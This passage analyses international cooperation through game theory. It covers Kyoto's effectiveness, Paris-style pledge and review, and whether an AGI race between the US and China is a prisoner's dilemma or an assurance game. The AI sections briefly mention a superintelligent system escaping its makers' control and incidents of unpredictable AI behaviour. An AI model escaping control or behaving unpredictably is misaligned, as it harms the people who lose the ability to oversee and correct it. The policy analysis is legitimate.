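Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They matched countries that had limits with similar countries that didn't, then compared how emissions changed in each group. Countries with limits emitted about 7 percent less than they otherwise would have.

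Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that estimates of this kind are spurious. Comparing changes in emissions works only if countries with and without limits would have followed the same trend had there been no treaty, and their trends had already diverged before 1997. Suppose a rich country's emissions would have stayed at 100 with or without Kyoto, while a developing country's grew from 100 to 110. The comparison would credit Kyoto with a cut of 10 that never happened. Matching each country that had limits with a similar one that did not reduces the problem, but there are few good matches because nearly all rich countries had limits.

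Almer and Winkler built a "synthetic" version of each of 15 Western countries by averaging places without Kyoto limits, weighted so that the result resembled the real country's emissions and economy before the treaty. One version of the test used American states, which are rich and had no Kyoto limits. They found no significant lasting effect in any country. The same method detected the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, so it can pick up large changes. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reported "very little evidence" of a reduction.

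Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method that analyses the countries together, and again found a reduction of about 7 percent. An effect too small to detect in one country may be detectable across many, which could explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues estimate 9 percent, but they count every country that ratified, including China and Fiji, which had no emission limits, so their estimate is weak evidence of whether the limits worked.

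The best estimate is that Kyoto cut emissions in countries with limits by between zero and about 7 percent. Industrialised countries emitted roughly 14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2009. Even if Kyoto had cut emissions by 7 percent in all of them, including the United States, the reduction would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year. China's annual emissions grew by more than twice that amount between 1997 and 2005.

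### Accounting rules and carbon markets

Kyoto's defenders judge it by more than emissions cuts. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun describes the treaty as the start of a longer process. Countries with limits had to set up national emissions inventories and registries of allowances, and governments gained experience of trading emissions across borders. These achievements matter because governments have to detect cheating before they can respond to it. But Canada's excess emissions were public for years, and nobody could do much about them.

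The markets had expensive flaws. Barrett cites research by Michael Wara on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release when they make a common refrigerant. Factories could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying the gas as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Wara estimated that paying directly for the equipment to eliminate these emissions would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

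### Did the prisoner's dilemma predict this?

Harris (2007), in *Collective Action on Climate Change*, argues that the theory of free riding was enough to predict the failure of climate cooperation from its earliest days, but he wrote with hindsight, after the American withdrawal. Barrett has a better claim to have predicted the failure, because he argued in 1998, before Kyoto had produced any results, that the treaty would do little to deter countries from staying out or breaking their limits. He was right about countries staying out. However, *The Economist* had already predicted in December 1997 that the Senate would never approve the treaty, and that prediction required only knowledge of American politics.

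The prediction that countries would break their limits was less accurate. In 2008 Barrett warned that compliance might get worse, and listed large gaps between emissions and targets for Japan, New Zealand and Spain. All three complied, while Canada, which had one of the widest gaps, withdrew from the protocol. Japan and Spain bought credits even though no one could have punished them effectively for refusing. A country in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would not do that, but this is not strong evidence against the model, because surplus allowances made compliance cheaper.

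The coalition model is harder to test. It predicts three members in the example, but 36 countries kept their limits. An economist could bring the number closer to three by arguing that most of those limits required little effort and that the European Union acted as one player. This would count as a successful prediction only if the economist had decided how to count the members before seeing the result. Harstad also points out that Kyoto and the 2015 Paris Agreement are the only two global climate agreements available to study.

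Deadlock could explain much of the same history. The European Community offered in 1992 to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same, and before Kyoto it offered a 15 percent cut on similar terms. The others refused both times, though they may have been bargaining or doubted that the cuts could be enforced. But Sunstein thinks the United States expected Kyoto to cost it far more than it would gain. If so, a stronger penalty would only have given it another reason to stay out. Some political scientists go further and argue that free riding was never the main obstacle to climate policy.

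## The Paris Agreement and the dispute over free riding

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 abandoned Kyoto's negotiated limits. Nearly every country joined, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Economists who see free riding as the main obstacle to climate policy have little reason to expect much from it. Political scientists who blame domestic opposition worry less about the lack of penalties, since penalties between governments would not have removed that opposition.

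### How pledge and review works

Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5 °C. Every five years, each country submits a pledge called a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than its last one. It then reports on its progress. Experts check the reports, other governments can ask questions about them, and all members periodically assess whether their combined efforts are enough. The treaty obliges a country to submit a pledge and report on it, but not to achieve it.

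Barrett argued that a climate treaty needs participation, compliance and deep cuts. The Paris Agreement secured participation by leaving compliance and the depth of cuts to each government. Its supporters hoped that public comparison would embarrass governments that did too little and reassure the rest that others were doing their share. Such reassurance can be enough to sustain cooperation in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, public comparison helps only if governments dislike criticism enough for it to change their payoffs.

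### A laboratory version of Paris

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016) tested whether review makes people contribute more. Barrett and Dannenberg put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, representing cheap and expensive ways to limit climate change. Students could keep their chips or contribute them, and each contributed chip, black or red, paid €0.05 to every member of the group.

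Each group also faced a possible catastrophe that would cost every member €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip above 50 made it 2 percentage points less likely, so a group that contributed all 100 chips was safe. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing expensive ones too.

Above 50 chips, one more red chip was worth €0.45 to each player: €0.05 directly and €0.40 from the lower risk of losing €20. The group gained €2.25, but the contributor gave up €1 to get €0.45. The expected payoffs below include a separate fund of €19 that each player received.

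| What the players do | Payoff to one player |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything while the other four give everything (T) | €30.50 |
| Everyone gives everything (R) | €24.00 |
| Nobody gives anything (P) | €14.50 |
| Gives everything while the other four keep everything (S) | €0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The instructions did not mention climate or cooperation. The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages, seeing one another's choices after each. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6. They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

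Groups without review set an average target of 84 chips, pledged 74.7 and contributed 58.1, according to slides by Barrett (2015). Groups that expected grades at the end contributed 19 percent more, which reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. If grading had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time. The other two kinds of review made no significant difference to contributions. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

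Review had a clearer effect on what players said. Grading the pledges, or grading everything at the end, raised the targets players proposed by about 13 chips. Higher targets went with higher pledges, and players who pledged more, or expected more from the others, tended to contribute more. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review had no direct effect on contributions but a small indirect one, through targets, pledges and expectations. The effect of review on targets is more certain than the later steps, because Barrett and Dannenberg assigned the type of review at random but not the pledges. A generous player may pledge more and give more without the pledge influencing the contribution.

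A few free riders greatly reduced what their groups gave. Only one of the eleven groups that gave at least 75 chips included a player who had contributed five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 such players. Others who had been willing to contribute saw these low contributions and cut back in the second stage.

Barrett and Dannenberg think countries should keep pledge and review but combine it with other measures, because it may help a little and did no harm in their game. They expect the real problem to be harder, because it involves many more players and because countries state their pledges in ways that are difficult to compare. Their experiment could not show whether climate policy is a prisoner's dilemma, because they chose the payoffs. The students who played the game also faced no pressure from groups such as coal miners or carmakers, as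 governments do.

### Winners and losers at home

Those domestic interests are central to *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018; final version 2020). Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed archives, interviews with officials and data on climate policies to see whether governments behave as the theory of free riding suggests. They found that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty exists to control free riding. In their view, climate policy is mainly a distributive conflict within each country, between those who would gain from it and those who would lose.

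A hypothetical example shows how such a conflict could drive policy. Suppose a carbon tax would cost a country's fossil fuel and heavy industries 5 and benefit everyone else in the country by 4. A government that depends little on those industries might give their losses half weight, so it would value the tax at 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and adopt it. Its successor might instead give everyone else's gains half weight, so it would value the tax at 2 − 5 = −3 and repeal it, even though nothing had changed abroad.

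Some history fits this account. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. When the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, other governments went ahead. But some governments said they were waiting for others. In 1992 the European Community offered a tax on the condition that other countries acted too. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without setting limits for developing countries.

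The senators may have feared free riding, or they may have used it as an argument for protecting domestic industries. Aklin and Mildenberger say more generally that claims about free riding, even cautious ones, often predict the same behaviour as claims about domestic conflict. A government that does nothing may be free riding or may be influenced by its coal industry, and its inaction alone does not show which.

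### What a free-riding model predicts

Aklin and Mildenberger assume that if free riding were the problem, countries would match one another's policies and would do nothing without a treaty to restrain free riders. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so finding that countries behave otherwise does not test those models.

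The first part of their reply follows from the basic ten-country model. In that model, a free rider's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so it has no reason to match them. Repeated play can lead to matching but does not guarantee it.

For the second part, suppose each of ten countries chooses how much to cut. Each unit a country cuts brings every country a benefit of 1, and cutting x units costs that country x²/2. The marginal cost is then x, so a country acting only for itself cuts until x = 1.

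| What each country cuts | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|
| 1 unit, its own best choice | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| 10 units, the best for all together | 100 − 50 = 50 |

Every country in this example has a climate policy even without a treaty, but each is free riding because it cuts emissions by only a tenth as much as would be best for the group. If one country stopped cutting, the other nine would still cut 1 unit each.

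The reply shows that a country with its own climate policy can still be free riding. It is a weaker answer to Aklin and Mildenberger's complaint that the two theories predict the same behaviour. If a free-riding model allows countries to act or not to act, and to match others or ignore them, a researcher needs other evidence to prefer it to an explanation based on domestic politics. Such evidence could include a government's own estimates of the costs and benefits of further cuts, or records showing that it rejected a policy because other countries would not follow, even though its own voters and industries wanted it.

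### Do conditional pledges persuade anyone?

A government that wants others to match its efforts can make part of its pledge conditional. In 2009 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30 percent if other countries made comparable efforts. It never formally adopted the higher target. Poorer countries often promise additional cuts if they receive money or technology.

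*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments on how the public responds to such offers, conducted in ten countries with large emissions. Only unconditional pledges by a foreign government raised support for more ambitious policy in other countries. Governments seeking money or technology won foreign support for providing it only when they combined their conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one. In most countries, people favoured making part of their own country's pledge conditional only if the unconditional part at least matched the average needed to prevent dangerous warming.

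Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges are better suited to building domestic support than to getting other countries to make deeper cuts. This is a problem for applying the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to climate, since that logic recommends offering "we will if you will." However, voters do not negotiate treaties, and a finance ministry might respond to a conditional offer even if the public does not.

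The first result is also some evidence against the idea that other countries' actions hardly matter. People supported more ambition at home after a foreign government committed itself unconditionally. Players in an assurance game would respond the same way to evidence that others will restrain themselves, although people may simply have thought it fair to do their part.

### Cheap cuts first, expensive cuts later

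In *Cooperation and Discord in Global Climate Policy*, Keohane and Victor (2016) take a position between these two camps. They distinguish the shallow coordination that governments have achieved from the deep cooperation needed to limit warming effectively, which is much harder to organise. They suggest that many partial efforts, by different groups of countries on different problems, could build confidence and lead step by step to larger cuts. They do not think this approach will solve the climate problem without deeper cooperation.

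Under their distinction, both theories can be right at different stages. When cuts are cheap, domestic politics determines whether a country makes them, and the country has little reason to care what others do. As cuts become more expensive, the gap grows between what a country would do for itself and what would be best for everyone, so free riding becomes a larger obstacle. The early and late CFC cuts differed in much the same way.

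Hale (2020), in *Catalytic Cooperation*, is more hopeful because he expects early action to change later payoffs. He points out that emissions cuts often benefit the country that makes them, for example through cleaner air, that countries differ in how much they want to cut, and that action by some can make it easier for others. He argues that under these conditions free riding matters less, and the main barrier is that many governments lack a reason to start. An agreement can help by encouraging willing countries to move first and giving the others repeated chances to join.

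Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 2.5 at first, and each country that acts lowers the cost for the rest by 0.3. Three of the ten countries each gain 2.6 from their own cuts, including local benefits such as cleaner air, and the other seven each gain 1.8. The three act because their gain exceeds the initial cost. This lowers the cost to 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, so the other seven act too. If only two countries gained 2.6, the cost would fall only to 1.9, and the other eight would not act because they would each gain only 1.8.

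No country in this example threatens or pays another, so a treaty like Paris looks more sensible than it does in Barrett's models. But the result depends on how many countries are willing to start and how much their efforts help the rest. The falling price of clean energy is the main evidence that this process is under way. If Paris is contributing to it, pledges should also become noticeably more ambitious from one round to the next.

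### Pledges and projected warming in late 2026

The latest round of pledges sets targets for 2035. About 95 percent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline (Tandon and Keating 2025, *UNEP*). By the end of March 2026, 104 of the 180 parties with an active pledge had submitted emissions targets for 2035, according to *The new NDCs for 2035* by PBL, a Dutch government research agency.

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares the pledges with what the Paris goals require. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the October 2026 edition, which measures all cuts relative to 2025 levels.

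| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8 percent | 11–15 percent |
| To keep warming below 2 °C | 11 percent | 24 percent |
| To return warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18 percent | 45 percent |

Staying within 1.5 °C throughout the century is no longer possible. In the most ambitious scenario UNEP still considers available, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and then falls as countries remove carbon dioxide from the air.

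*UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that UNEP expects warming of 2.6 °C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies. A year earlier, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (UNEP, 2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5 °C under pledges and the same 2.8 °C under current policies. The projection under pledges rose because the United States left the Paris Agreement and because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions.

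*Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research group Climate Action Tracker, similarly estimates warming of 2.6 °C under the 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7 °C under current policies. Including countries' longer-term targets lowers the estimate to 2.1 °C, but meeting those targets depends on governments decades from now. The report finds that the 2035 pledges did not meaningfully improve the outlook and that overall progress has stalled for five years.

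The order is the same as in the Magdeburg experiment, where targets exceeded pledges and pledges exceeded contributions. Even so, emissions growth slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year over the following decade, with emissions reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion. Nobody knows how much of the slowdown is due to Paris, since clean energy also spread faster than forecasters had expected.

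The slowdown gives Hale's account some support. The pledges do not, because two rounds after Paris they are still too weak even for the 2 °C goal, and the latest round barely changed the outlook.

### How others responded to the American withdrawal

The United States approved the Paris Agreement in 2016, left late in President Trump's first term and returned on 19 February 2021 under President Biden, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. It is also leaving the 1992 Framework Convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026).

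When a large emitter leaves, the theories predict different responses from the countries that remain.

| Account | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Free riding, with countries punishing defection | Others ease off or leave |
| Free riding, with each country acting for itself | Others continue, with cuts well short of what would be best for all |
| Domestic conflict | Each country's policy changes when the balance of power at home does |
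| Early movers lowering costs | Others continue, and do more as costs fall |

No other country had left by the time the second American withdrawal took effect, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. No country had followed the first withdrawal either. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, while Borenstein reports that all the other top 20 economies cut their carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels or slowed the growth of those emissions. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, estimated that the American policy change would add about 0.1 °C of warming by 2100.

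Johan Rockström, the director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks the true effect is probably larger, because other countries do less when the largest historical emitter does little. Climate Action Tracker says that Canada, New Zealand and the United States are reversing their climate policies. But this is not good evidence for Rockström's view, because New Zealand changed government in 2023, more than a year before the second American withdrawal began, and both Canada and New Zealand have domestic reasons for their reversals. Weak pledges elsewhere are not good evidence either, because pledges were also too weak while the United States was a member.

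The annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without its planned political pact. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries, blame the European Union. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Governments that wanted only to free ride could have signed such a weak text without giving anything up. The governments in Antalya disagreed about who should pay and how fast to act, which is closer to Fearon's bargaining problem than to free riding. Outside the formal talks, around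 80 countries endorsed a goal of getting 35 percent of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

The response so far counts against the idea that countries hold one another to climate policies by threatening to defect in return. However, governments prepare pledges years ahead, so they may still retaliate slowly. Some also had new reasons of their own to continue their climate policies. Climate Action Tracker notes that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz again exposed the risks of relying on imported fuel.

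Aklin and Mildenberger's account best explains the American reversals. Policy changed with each change of party in the White House, while the costs of cutting emissions and the behaviour of other countries changed much less. Free riding may still be important, because countries that each act for themselves would also have ignored the American exit and made pledges about as inadequate as the present ones.

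The European Union's unused offer of a 30 percent emissions cut is some of the better evidence that free riding limits how far willing countries go. Climate policy had broad support in much of Europe, yet governments made the more expensive part of their pledge depend on what other countries did. Even this case is ambiguous, because Poland, which got most of its electricity from coal, also opposed deeper cuts.

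## Which game researchers assign to advanced AI

Researchers who disagree about ozone or climate can test their theories against treaties and emissions data. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so researchers who classify AI development as a game mostly argue about assumed payoffs. Some write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work, and others about superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human abilities. Most treat the United States and China as the two players and ask whether either would hold back if it were sure the other would.

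### RAND's dividing line

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reduces the question to a single inequality. In its model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline path and an accelerated path that puts less effort into managing risk. One country will reach AGI first and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B, which includes its gains from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

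If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers. The last two columns below use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| R: both stay on the baseline path | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
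| P: both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| S: only its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.25 × 8 = 2 in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and an assurance game (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if c is above 2.

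The two countries may still race in the assurance game. By the earlier formula for assurance games, a country does better on the baseline path only if it thinks the probability that its rival will take that path is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 67 percent when c = 3 and 10 percent when c = 20. But however large c is, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate will accelerate too, because both will incur c anyway.

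That result depends on assuming that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, and that the danger is the same whoever wins. If instead both countries lose c only when an accelerating country wins, a country that stays on the baseline path against an accelerating rival has a one-in-four chance of avoiding the loss. When c exceeds 8, each country does better on the baseline path whatever its rival does, so the game is harmony.

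The model also excludes deadlock, because R always exceeds P by exactly c. This version includes no penalty for slower development itself, so it does not fit a government that regards delay as a serious loss.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks, but acknowledge that real governments may not. In that case, one government's optimism about the risks can be enough to cause a race that the other would rather avoid. If Washington put c at 1 and Beijing put it at 3, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did. Beijing, expecting this, would accelerate too, since 3 is better than 1.

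### A game that can end in any round

Retaliation works in a repeated game because the defector has to keep playing, but a country that reaches AGI first may never face retaliation. In RAND's repeated version, each round has a fixed probability that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries collect smaller returns from the AI they already have.

Without those smaller returns, the condition for restraint under the grim strategy is still δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), but δ is now the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With c = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month, restraint can last if countries respond within six months, because the chance that AGI has not arrived by then is 53 percent. At seven months that chance is 48 percent, which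 is too low. The threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer. If the monthly chance rises to 30 percent, countries have to respond within one month.

The returns countries collect before AGI arrives can also discourage restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is likely to take many rounds, cooperation can last as long as both countries earn more per round on the baseline path than they would if both accelerated. It isn't obvious why they would, since faster development should usually bring better products sooner. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the countries can expect nine rounds of returns before AGI arrives. With c = 1, mutual restraint is worth 1 more to each country than a race when AGI arrives. If racing earned each country an extra 0.12 per round, the total of 1.08 would outweigh that benefit, and both would prefer the race. The repeated game can therefore be a deadlock, which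 is impossible in the single-play version.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that shows the opposite change. In a single round, the payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which make it a deadlock. But unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better by always being safe, although unsafe play is still more tempting in every round.

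### When disaster also strikes the winner

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Advocates of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but say it makes winning dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before that happened. A system able to defeat every military would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

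They illustrate the game with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back as long as it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

Researchers disagree about T, the payoff to a state that builds superintelligence when nobody else does. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and security, so a state would gain little from building it alone. Schelling made a similar assumption about the superpowers. This assumption is harder to defend if some leaders want superiority for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman themselves report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for using superintelligence to achieve "robust military superiority".

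Fear of disaster does not always lead to restraint, even in their account. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If that government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds, though it might gladly have stopped if it had been sure that China would stop too.

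Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at an assurance game in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Their classification depends on raising the value of neither side racing from 3 to 5, which they justify by arguing that deterrence and cooperation would reduce the dangers.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give formulas that show how bad losing control would have to be to change the game. They express the harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused to make its system safe. For two evenly matched states that are fairly certain superintelligence is possible, and a winner that takes everything, the formulas give the following results.

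| Harm from losing control, relative to a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Assurance game: both pause or both race |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to take risks to build something that may be impossible.

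The result changes when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and the harm is 2. The leader then does best by pausing, whatever its rival does, while the state behind does best by racing, since that is its only real chance of winning. The leader's caution may therefore not lead its rival to hold back, even if both governments fear the same disaster.

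### Nuclear, climate and ozone precedents

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) draws on the nuclear arms race and warns that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma unless governments and companies intervene. He takes the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections as one model for preventing this. But he expects cooperation on AI to offer more than nuclear arms control did, because shared safety research becomes more valuable as more developers contribute to it. That would make AI more like the ozone example with a trade ban, in which joining is the better choice once enough others have joined. Young proves that cooperation can last if these gains are large enough, but he does not show that they are. Under his plan, leading developers would also share their trained models with one another, giving up much of the advantage they are competing for.

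Critics doubt that nuclear history is a good guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports objections that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that governments do not agree on AI's dangers the way they agreed on the bomb's after Hiroshima. The second contrast is overstated, because although governments in 1946 could see what the bomb did, the Soviet Union kept building one and the talks on international control failed.

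The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) lists other differences. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it may be unable to respond to a rival that already controls superintelligence. Governments also had decades to build nuclear diplomacy, and could detect nuclear tests more easily than they can see what happens in a data centre.

The same post argues that climate change is also a poor precedent. It describes overfishing and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas that turn into assurance games as the damage becomes visible and defectors gain less. With AI, the harm may not build up visibly, capability does not run out like a fish stock, and a leader's advantage may grow with time. The post concludes that AI will remain a prisoner's dilemma as long as each side believes it can race and win.

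The claim about climate change is doubtful. Governments can already see warming, but they have not yet pledged enough to meet even the 2 °C goal. In the ten-country model, greater damage raises b, each country's benefit from its own action. Once b exceeds the cost of that action, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony without becoming an assurance game in between.

The post concedes that the game would become an assurance game if countries came to expect that racing would make them lose control of what they built, which weakens the claim about AI. Evidence of that risk could emerge, and Roussel and colleagues think a growing number of incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour is already changing the debate.

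Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks AI combines a danger of extinction, like that of nuclear and biological weapons, with the economic sacrifice that environmental rules can require. He surveyed nuclear, biological and naval arms treaties along with the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, but the limits in most AI proposals are expected to be temporary.

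Finke suggests a fixed period in which a new organisation would decide when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long.

A temporary limit on AI differs greatly from Montreal's permanent cuts, which gave companies reason to invest in substitutes. As Finke recognises, a temporary limit gives companies reason to prepare for its end. If everyone knows the end date, the game also has a last round.

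In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) cites nuclear, ozone and climate agreements as evidence that rivals can cooperate, but models a pause in AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After adding the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development, he gets payoffs of 3.2 for advancing alone (T), 2.5 for pausing together (R), 1 for advancing together (P) and 0.6 for pausing alone (S). The classification depends on the 20 percent estimate. If that risk were above 34 percent, T would fall below R and the game would become an assurance game.

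Gan also points out that a country that starts cheating later in a pause can advance faster, because both countries keep adding computing power during it. The ozone treaty did not have this problem, since a country that stopped making CFCs did not become quicker at making them. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Restraint can last for about 19 months, after which monitoring closely enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

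### Whose preferences are these?

| Model | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |
| *Why AGI is not like climate change* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Gan | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
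| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, single round | 2.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | Deadlock |

The numbers are on different scales, so only their order within each row matters for the classification. None of these models bases its payoffs on a survey of officials like the one Plous ran during the Cold War. Gan says the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

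Roussel and colleagues conclude from polls, expert statements and government actions that concern about losing control is rising. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That result does not show what respondents would want if China went ahead, or if it stopped. Most of the government actions they cite, including an American executive order and the first international AI safety summit, date from 2023 and 2024, under a different American administration.

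Opponents of a pause leave a similar gap. Roussel and colleagues quote an argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, and they read it as a point about stopping alone. Read that way, it implies that the payoff when both sides race (P) is higher than the payoff for stopping alone (S), which is true in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and deadlock. Nicholson's railway memorandum also never considered the case in which neither side built. To distinguish the games, a survey would have to ask officials whether they would keep racing if they were certain that China had stopped, and whether they would prefer a race to a mutual halt.

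It is also uncertain whether China is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that it is. But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's plans do not establish what its government wants. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the situation resembles Plous's perceptual dilemma, with Americans racing in response to an intention that China does not have. China might then start racing because it believed the American account.

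### Agreements in place by December 2026

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the US government was considering making the accord legally binding.

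*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The article lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

The accord covers American companies and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In RAND's model, it would mainly lower c by making fast development safer. That helps if the countries are racing anyway. In the earlier example, reducing c from 3 to 1 raises each country's payoff in a race from 3 to 5. But it also turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so two countries that had been holding back, for a payoff of 6 each, would now be tempted to race.

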